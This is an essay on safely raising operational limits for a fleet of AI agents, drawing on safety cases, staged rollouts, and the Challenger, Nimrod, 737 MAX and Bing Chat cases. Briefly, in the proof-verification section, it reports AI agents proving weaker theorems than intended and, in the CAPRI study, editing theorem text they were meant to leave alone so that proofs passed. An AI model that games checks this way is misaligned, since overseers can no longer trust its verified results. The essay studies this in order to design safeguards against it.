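A proof can come with a limit that nobody asked for. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but only for data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). Compression doesn't require this limit. The AI chose it because it was enough to finish the proof, and de Moura expects such unnecessary limits to disappear as the tools improve. Until they do, a company that later allowed larger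 files would be outside the verified range, and would know this only if somebody had read the theorem.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an AI-written cryptographic encoder passed its proofs but was correct for only one set of parameters. Nobody had specified that it should work for the others.

Proofs also apply only to the code they cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had an AI agent run more than 105 million test inputs against the new zlib. The agent found no memory faults in the application code, but it found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a serious memory fault in the system that runs every Lean program. This is a strong result for the proved code, since both faults were outside it.

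Suppose the company asks an agent to prove Claim A for 80 instances. Here are two theorems that the agent might prove instead:

- "No two instances hold the same lock at once." This stays true even if the library frees the oldest lock to make room. The first instance no longer holds the lock, but it is still editing the account.
- "If there are at most 64 instances, no two ever edit the same account at once." This is the right property with a limit attached, and the limit is below 80.

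A checker would accept both. The right theorem mentions editing, has no limit on the number of instances, and is short enough to read in a minute. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) likewise says that people reviewing a proof can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

An agent may also change the theorem while trying to repair the proof. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) examined 144 AI repairs that the proof checker had accepted and found that six had altered text the AI was supposed to leave alone. All six came from setups in which the AI could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it never broke this rule and succeeded almost as often (29 of 36 attempts, compared with 31). The company should therefore keep the theorem in a file that the agent can't change.

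It should also break the system on purpose. If an engineer changes the model so that the library frees locks that are still in use, the proof of Claim A ought to fail. If the proof still passes, the theorem is about something other than Claim A. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a large verification project in which the agents' own checks had passed in every faulty case the paper lists. Deliberate faults, comparisons with other programs and independent review revealed the mistakes.

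### Testing at the new limit and beyond

Once the proof and the design are ready, the company has to test whether the real system behaves as the safety case assumes. The main choice is what traffic to test it with. Artificial traffic is easy to produce in any quantity, but it tends to be more uniform than real traffic.

A load test exercises the account locks only when two instances need the same account at once. Going from 40 instances to 80 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 780 to 3,160. If the test picks from a million accounts at random, the chance that any pair needs the same one at a given moment is still only about 0.3%, so the test could run for hours and hardly exercise the locks. If the instances all work on the same 1,000 accounts, as they might for one large business customer, about three pairs will conflict at any moment. Replaying the company's busiest real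 day, with the number of customers doubled and the large ones kept large, would be much more informative than millions of random requests.

The test of the review queue should make all 80 agents flag an action in the same minute, then add a second burst soon afterwards. This should fill the queue and make the agents pause. The test should also use real reviewers, because a script that answers every item after exactly five minutes doesn't reproduce how people tire, hurry or approve things they haven't read.

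New reviewers are the part of the plan most likely to go wrong. With 24 reviewers, capacity is 288 items an hour and utilisation at 80 instances is again 83%. If the 12 new reviewers take seven minutes per item in their first month, capacity falls to 247 an hour and utilisation rises to 97%. The guarantee would then be at risk even though the rota showed the right number of people.

The company should then keep increasing the load past 80 until something breaks. More than 80 instances can run under a limit of 80. For example, if engineers update the software by starting eight new instances before they stop eight old ones, 88 run for a few minutes. Testing past the limit also shows how the system fails. The company already suspects the lock table, but the log writer or some other part with no safety label, like the steam dryers after the power uprate at Quad Cities, might fail first.

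The message-board tests with 80 agents should also be run before the limit is raised. If 80 agents make more mistakes per action than 40 do, the rate in Claim C doesn't hold for 80.

### Raising the limit in steps

Raising the limit in steps protects the company from whatever its tests missed, and can also keep reviewer utilisation under the 90% trigger for Claim B. If the company adds ten instances and three reviewers at a time, and waits for the new reviewers to get up to speed before adding more, utilisation stays below 89%, even with new reviewers taking seven minutes.

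Each step requires a decision about how long to hold the limit before raising it again. A four-week hold would include the end of a month, when many businesses send invoices and refunds, and would give the new reviewers time to learn. Two days in a quiet week would reveal little. However, four weeks is too short to test Claim C, which gives a rate of one seriously wrong action in 100 million. Fifty instances take 1.4 million actions in that time, and if none goes seriously wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 470,000.

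Before each increase, the company should write down what would make it return to the previous limit. Otherwise people will argue about whether a bad week justifies going back, and by then some of them will have promised the new capacity to customers.

A company usually loses the ability to lower the limit again because it has promised the new capacity to customers. Suppose it reaches 80 instances, signs customers who bring 80,000 actions a day, and then discovers a fault. It can still set the limit back to 40, but 40 instances do only 40,000 actions a day. After a week, 280,000 refunds and account changes would be waiting, and managers may well decide that living with the fault is better. Going back one step, from 80 to 70, would add a much more manageable 10,000 a day to the backlog. The company can also delay selling the capacity of each step until its hold is over. This is the most expensive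 condition in the procedure, and probably the one that sales staff will fight hardest.

The company should also practise returning to the lower limit. Each instance has to finish its current edit before it stops, and it is better to learn how long that takes before an emergency.

The last step is to update the safety case. The company should rewrite the argument and reset the triggers to match the new evidence. If it only replaced every 40 with 80, the safety case would cite a model check for Claim A that nobody ran at 80, although the claim is now supported by a different kind of proof. The company should also keep the old version. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that preserves each validated safety case, with an outside body checking new ones before they are added. After an accident, investigators could then see what the company believed at the time.

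### The company's decision

Twenty-four reviewers clear a queue of 120 in 25 minutes, the same time 12 reviewers took to clear 60. The average wait falls from 1.1 minutes to about 22 seconds, because a larger team sharing one queue less often has every reviewer busy at once. A queue of 600 would take the 24 reviewers 125 minutes.

Claim C is the difficult one. Keeping the yearly number of errors where it was would take another 300 million clean tests. The company could run them in simulation, as it did before, but not by the date that the business side wants. It can wait, or it can accept more risk and say so. It chooses to accept the risk for a year, and the decision reads:

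> The instance limit may rise from 40 to 80 in steps of ten, with a hold of at least four weeks at each step. Every step adds three trained reviewers to each shift and 15 places to the queue, so at 80 instances there will be 24 reviewers and a queue depth of 120. The agents still pause when the queue is full. We refuse the queue depth of 600 because the last item would wait more than two hours, and nobody has shown that a doubtful account change can safely wait that long. Claim A now rests on a proof for any number of instances. The first step may begin only when the lock table has 100 entries and the library rejects new locks when it is full. Agents may edit accounts only through software that checks the lock. Claim B stays at about 30 minutes, at average speed. Claim C stays at one serious error in 100 million actions, for the kinds of customer we have tested and for sessions of up to 50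 actions. The software will now enforce that session length instead of allowing 200. We have no evidence that would keep the yearly risk where it was. At 80 instances we should expect up to 0.29 serious errors a year, with up to a 25% chance of at least one. The finance director, who accepted the earlier figure and is not responsible for sales, accepts this one for twelve months. By then we need 300 million more clean tests or a new decision. The cap on total refunds per hour does not rise. We go back one step if two instances edit the same account, if an unflagged serious error occurs, if utilisation averages more than 90% over a week, or if reviewers miss more planted mistakes than they did at 40 instances. Sales staff may not promise the capacity of a step until its hold has ended.

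The business side gets its 80 instances about three months after the first step, with twice the review staff. It is reasonable to ask whether that is still profitable, but that question is outside the scope of the safety case.

### What an independent reviewer should ask to see

A decision like this can look thorough and still be worthless. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had been judged safe in its recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

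*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists what was wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write it. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was good.

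Haddon-Cave also counts heavier use among the causes of the accident, which matters for a growing company. The air force had been flying its ageing Nimrods much more since the late 1990s. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A manager who points to two good years at 40 instances is making the same argument with less evidence.

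Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. But they share his worry that safety cases can become paperwork, and they think those for frontier AI may be heading the same way. Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to finish a system, test it, and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They want a hazard log kept from the start of development to the end of use, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

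The criticism is a little unfair to Claim C, since nobody knows how to design a language model that makes no serious errors, and testing is the best evidence available. But it applies well to raised limits, because a safety case written to justify a launch and then put away won't show whether the system is still safe when usage doubles.

So an independent reviewer shouldn't be satisfied with the decision above, however sensible it sounds. He or she should ask for things that are hard to fake:

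- The record of limits. The reviewer picks one verified value and asks to see its evidence that day. NATS needed several weeks to find the test results for the module that failed.
- The theorem behind Claim A, in full, and a run of the checker with the lock table fault put back in. The proof should fail.
- The traffic used in the load test, and what broke first when the load went past 80. If the answer is that nothing broke, the test stopped too early.
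- A conversation with the people who review flagged actions, including those on the night shift. Do they know that the safety case gives them five minutes an item? How often do they take less?
- Every open risk, with the name of the person who accepted it. That person should be able to explain the 25% without notes.
- A return from one step to the step before, carried out while the reviewer watches.
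- An earlier request that the company refused or cut down. If there has never been one, the reviewer should ask what a request would have to look like to fail.

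## Commercial pressure to treat limits as temporary

The hypothetical company refused to raise the queue depth to 600, but somebody will probably ask again. When they do, supporters of the increase will have better quantitative evidence than its opponents.

Under the original limit of 40 instances, the company held back another 40 that would have earned £8,000 a day, at £200 each, and the sales staff could name customers who had gone elsewhere. At the highest error rate Claim C allows, those extra instances would also have made about one serious error every seven years. Nobody could name the customer whose account the limit had protected, because that error hadn't happened.

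Suppose a manager had simply doubled the limit and stayed in the job for three years. The extra instances would have brought in £8.8 million. If Claim C still held, there would have been at least a 64% chance that the extra instances made no serious error in that time. In that case, the next manager would have seen that the limit had been doubled without harm, and might well have concluded that the old one was too strict.

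A period without serious errors is often only weak evidence that the error rate is low. Suppose an engineer thinks the rate of serious errors is equally likely to be one in 100 million actions or one in 10 million. Eighty instances take 2.4 million actions in a month. The chance of a month without a serious error is 98% at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one, so after such a month the engineer's confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to 55%. After a year without a serious error it should be 93%, but only if someone would have noticed an error that no agent flagged.

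Near misses tend to make people feel safer. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped prevent failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They seemed to feel safer even if they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore give the same risk estimate as last year and still be more willing to approve a higher limit.

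### Drift and the normalization of deviance

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that organisations under competitive pressure move towards accidents without anyone deciding to take more risk. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three boundaries. The company fails financially if work crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and accidents can happen if it crosses the third. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move work towards the third. This movement happens in small steps that come from everyday variations in how people work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

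The third boundary is hard to see because hazardous systems usually have several defences. If one department weakens a defence, nothing visible happens as long as the others work, so the department can't tell how much it has reduced safety. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had also moved it to a route with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision saved somebody money or time, and none of the people who made them could see how they combined.

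The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She used the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept a departure from the rules because it hasn't yet caused harm. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on the main O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets, after 14 of the previous 24 missions, including 9 of the last 10. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle. Their condition should have held up launches, but managers kept waiving that constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. Each damaged seal became the standard for judging the next, much as happened with the invented company's ten small raises.

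By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with losing as many as one flight in eight. They also provided little evidence about launching in the cold. The forecast for the launch was about −1 °C, and the engineers didn't have enough data to show that the seals worked below 12 °C. In a safety case, 12 °C would be the lower limit of the verified range. When some engineers objected the evening before, managers told them to provide evidence for their concerns, but should have asked for evidence that the seals would work.

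NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and punctured a wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem months before the accident.

Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch decision only partly to pressure to launch. She also blamed knowledge that stayed within separate groups and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from an American health agency. A company could still have both problems after removing every sales target.

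### Whether drift is visible only in hindsight

Rasmussen drew on decades of field research, but his main evidence for drift came from court reports on accidents, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Vaughan had unusually extensive records, as she told Times Higher Education, but they came from one organisation. The later literature adds less than its size suggests, because 21 of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed used secondary data and another seven were case studies.

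One objection to the idea of drift is that researchers mostly study organisations that had an accident. A company that loosens its limits without causing harm doesn't get a court report, so nobody knows how often drift ends in disaster. Investigators also know which deviations turned out to matter, while people at the time saw hundreds and didn't know which ones would. *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, a critical blog post, argues that describing events as "drift" itself relies on hindsight. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that people tend to interpret an accident to fit the safety theory they already held, so even accidents may not show that a theory is wrong.

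This objection rules out using drift as a forecast, so nobody can conclude from three loosened limits that an accident is coming. Some evidence, though, doesn't rely on cases chosen because they ended in accidents. The best comes from experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, which compared reactions to successes, near misses and failures. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can show only that his account is consistent, not that companies behave that way.

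Someone deciding whether to raise a limit doesn't need the theory to be right. NASA could have compared −1 °C with 12 °C before the launch, just as the hypothetical company can compare 80 instances with 40.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. In 2016, during test flights, Boeing raised the largest movement MCAS could command in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it.

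The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compiled a history of how the FAA certified the 737 MAX. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of a system on the previous model, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA. Boeing had also indicated early on that MCAS would rarely activate.

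Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the increase in MCAS's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max* (2020), which reported on the same investigation. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Several of its engineers said this was also the first time anyone had shown them a full picture of how the system worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

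Boeing told some people at the FAA about the number, but not those whose decisions depended on it. At the invented company, a platform engineer might tell the people who run the servers that a limit has been raised and assume that the safety team has heard too. The notice has to reach the person responsible for each claim that uses the limit.

According to HSToday, the inspector general's later audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA had decided on a light review based on a description of MCAS as a modest system, and the process did not require anyone to revisit that decision when MCAS became four times as powerful.

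The case fits Rasmussen's account only in part. Boeing made one large change rather than a series of small ones after each success, and it did so to improve the plane's handling, not to increase sales. Commercial pressure is easier to see in pilot training. Simulator sessions cost airlines money, and the Los Angeles Times cited sources who said Boeing had talked Lion Air, the airline in the first crash, out of requiring them. This doesn't prove that Boeing kept the change from training officials for commercial reasons, but it shows that the company had something to gain from MCAS looking minor.

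### Bing Chat's turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. On 17 February, the company capped conversations at 5 turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. In the announcement, Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most users found their answer within 5 turns, and that it would explore raising the cap.

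It then changed the limits eight times in under four months:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| About 17 March | 15 | 150 |
| Second half of March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised the limits within days, justifying the change in *The new Bing and Edge* by saying that many users wanted longer chats. The same post acknowledged that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions, which was why Microsoft was testing in public. It also announced an increase to 100 turns a day, which Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported on 24 February.

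Later explanations were shorter. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports that Microsoft didn't promote the move to eight turns in a press release or blog post, and that an executive, Mikhail Parakhin, confirmed it on Twitter. A few days later he wrote, "Seems to be holding up fine, hope to increase again soon" (quoted in Endicott, *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*). Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, cited "steady progress with quality of experience" for the move to ten turns, in a message reproduced in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023).

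Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) gave no reason for raising the cap to 15 turns, the length at which the company had reported trouble a month earlier. The final raise, which Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) dated to 1 June, took the cap from 20 turns to 30, twice the 15 turns at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Microsoft's release note for that raise didn't mention the original problem either.

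Microsoft was also changing the chatbot as it raised the cap, so the increases were not purely drift. The March notes describe an improvement that let the chatbot take in more of a conversation in one mode. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* linked the gradual increases to background work, including tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what. Those changes address the stated reason for the cap, so 30 turns with the June version may have been safer than 15 with the February one.

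The public posts don't include a result that would show whether long conversations still confused the model, such as the share of bad replies between turns 16 and 30 on the new version. Microsoft may have measured this privately. Its published reasons for raising the limit were that users wanted more, that quality was improving and that the last raise had gone well. Of these, only the improvement in quality is relevant to whether long conversations were still a problem.

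### Usage limits in 2026, and a release held back

More recent raises are harder to judge. When Anthropic gained computing capacity in May 2026, it raised some rate limits more than tenfold on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In October 2026 OpenAI doubled usage limits after complaints.

No public evidence shows that either set of limits was a safety condition. Companies ordinarily limit usage when they are short of computing power, and Anthropic's timing fits that explanation well. If that was the reason, the limits were capacity settings and the companies were right to raise them.

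Outsiders can't rule out the other possibility, though, because the limit would look the same to a customer either way. A rate limit can also cap how many suspicious requests a misuse monitor passes to human reviewers, or how quickly one account can try different ways around a safeguard. If a safety argument depended on either number, a tenfold raise would need the same kind of check as the invented company's raise.

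In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A new model brings in revenue and customers compare it with competitors' models, so the business lost by waiting is as visible as the business lost by refusing work. Anthropic also tied the end of the pause to the state of a safeguard rather than a date, which is how a safety condition should work.

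The pause is useful evidence that companies don't always yield to commercial pressure. However, it was only days old at the start of December, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during it. Anthropic also needs to define "improved" filters with a number. If it decides how good the filters must be only after seeing how good they are, it will face the same pressure when it makes that decision.

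### The case for raising limits

Most numbers in a configuration file have nothing to do with safety. If a company set a rate limit because it had too few chips, it should raise the limit when it has more.

The first value chosen for a limit is often a guess, even when the limit does matter for safety. Microsoft chose a limit of five turns less than two weeks after launch, although the trouble it had described began at fifteen. A wide margin was sensible while nobody understood the problem, but there was no reason to think five should be permanent. A company that never revises its guesses will also find it harder to set cautious first limits, because staff will expect those limits to stay.

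Caution can also be dangerous. Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals because of a safety check, and one of the stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The invented company's limit of 40 instances also forced it to turn away some account changes. Suppose those changes went to tired clerks, who made one serious error per million actions. On 14.6 million actions a year, the clerks would make about 14.6 serious errors, while the agents would make at most 0.146. The limit would then cause about a hundred times as many errors as it prevented.

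Raising the limit can also make financial sense, even after an honest accounting of accidents. The 40 extra instances would earn £2.92 million a year. Leaving aside other costs, that would cover their expected serious errors unless each one cost more than £20 million. This assumes that Claim C still holds at 80 instances and that the company, rather than its customers, pays for the errors.

Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than keeping far from it, because pressure wears away excessive margins unpredictably. He also pointed out that people rarely follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly.

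Experience can be good evidence for raising a limit if a mistake would show up quickly. If one long Bing conversation in 1,000 had gone badly and users held 10,000 of them a day, they would have had ten bad ones a day and posted screenshots by the evening. A week of "holding up fine" would then have been informative, but a week at 80 instances would be almost no evidence for Claim C, because its failures could be years apart. Anyone who argues from experience should therefore say how long it would take to notice a mistaken raise.

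### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Rasmussen discussed three ways to keep work away from the safety boundary. A company can widen the margin, but people tend to use up the extra room, as he thought they did with radar and anti-lock brakes. It can run safety campaigns, but these work only while they continue. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people who work near it.

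In software, the cheapest way to do this is to label the limits. After the raise to 80, the invented company's file might look like this:

```
instances: 80            # SAFETY: claims B and C, approved to 80
lock_table_size: 100     # SAFETY: claim A, never below instances
review_queue_depth: 120  # SAFETY: claim B, five per reviewer
log_batch_size: 500      # capacity only
```

Someone who wants 120 instances can now see that the lock table is too small, even though the proof behind Claim A covers any number. But a wrong label may be worse than none, because people will stop checking. For example, Cloudflare's limit of 200 features would probably have been labeled "capacity only".

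There are good reasons to expect labels to help, but little data. Sedlar and colleagues found that several researchers on normalization of deviance had acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much real-world interventions reduced the risk. Any company that adopts these remedies is therefore partly testing whether they work.

Hard enforcement has better support, at least for AI agents. The agents that Xia and colleagues tested never broke software-enforced locks, though they sometimes took other steps out of order. The tests didn't cover human managers, but a manager with a sales target has at least as much reason to skip a step. The people who request higher limits therefore shouldn't be able to edit the program that blocks values above the approved limits.

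The enforced limit can still differ from the approved one. In March 2023, Bing's cap fell from eight turns to six because of what Parakhin called a regression, a software change that breaks something that used to work. Endicott then had conversations of ten turns while the stated limit was eight. Neither error did any harm, but a similar one could raise a limit that the safety case depends on. Comparing the enforced values with the approved ones every day would catch such errors with little effort.

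The Challenger disaster suggests that an end date isn't enough to stop an emergency waiver from becoming permanent. NASA's managers repeatedly waived the launch constraint on the O-rings, and each successful flight made the next waiver easier to justify. A company should require new evidence to renew a waiver, not just another approval. If the evidence isn't ready after one renewal, the limit should go back down.

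The 737 MAX is a reason to want sign-off from someone without a revenue target. The Columbian reported that the FAA handed over more and more of the certification tasks to Boeing as the approval process went on. But an independent approver can be just as easily reassured by a year without an accident. NASA's managers accepted the damaged seals even though they weren't selling shuttle flights to meet a quarterly target, and the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments had nothing to sell either.

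What that person hears from senior leaders may matter more. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. When NASA's leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project, the organisation was better at recognising near misses instead of counting them as successes. This is a correlation within one agency, and other things may have changed at the same times, but it is some of the only evidence from real operations for any of these remedies.

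The wording of the request can also help. People take more precautions after a near miss when they hear it described as a disaster that almost happened than as one that was avoided. A form for raising a limit should include the question "What shows that this is safe at the new value?" rather than "Does anyone object?" The evening before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to answer the second question without enough data, and the launch went ahead.

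Finally, companies could publish the limits that their safety cases rely on. Because Microsoft announced its cap and the reason for it, anyone can compare its final cap of 30 turns with the 15 turns at which trouble began. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make such a comparison for the 2026 raises. But publishing the cap didn't slow Microsoft's raises. It may even have sped up the first one, since users who knew about the cap could complain about it.

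Publishing every number would also help attackers. If they knew that the invented company's review queue held 120 items, they could estimate how many flags would make the agents pause. The company could give the exact figures to an independent reviewer and publish only which kinds of limit are safety conditions and when each one last changed. For an ordinary capacity increase, one sentence would be enough: "No claim in our safety case depends on this limit." The company could write that in a minute once it had sorted its limits, which it should do before raising any of them.
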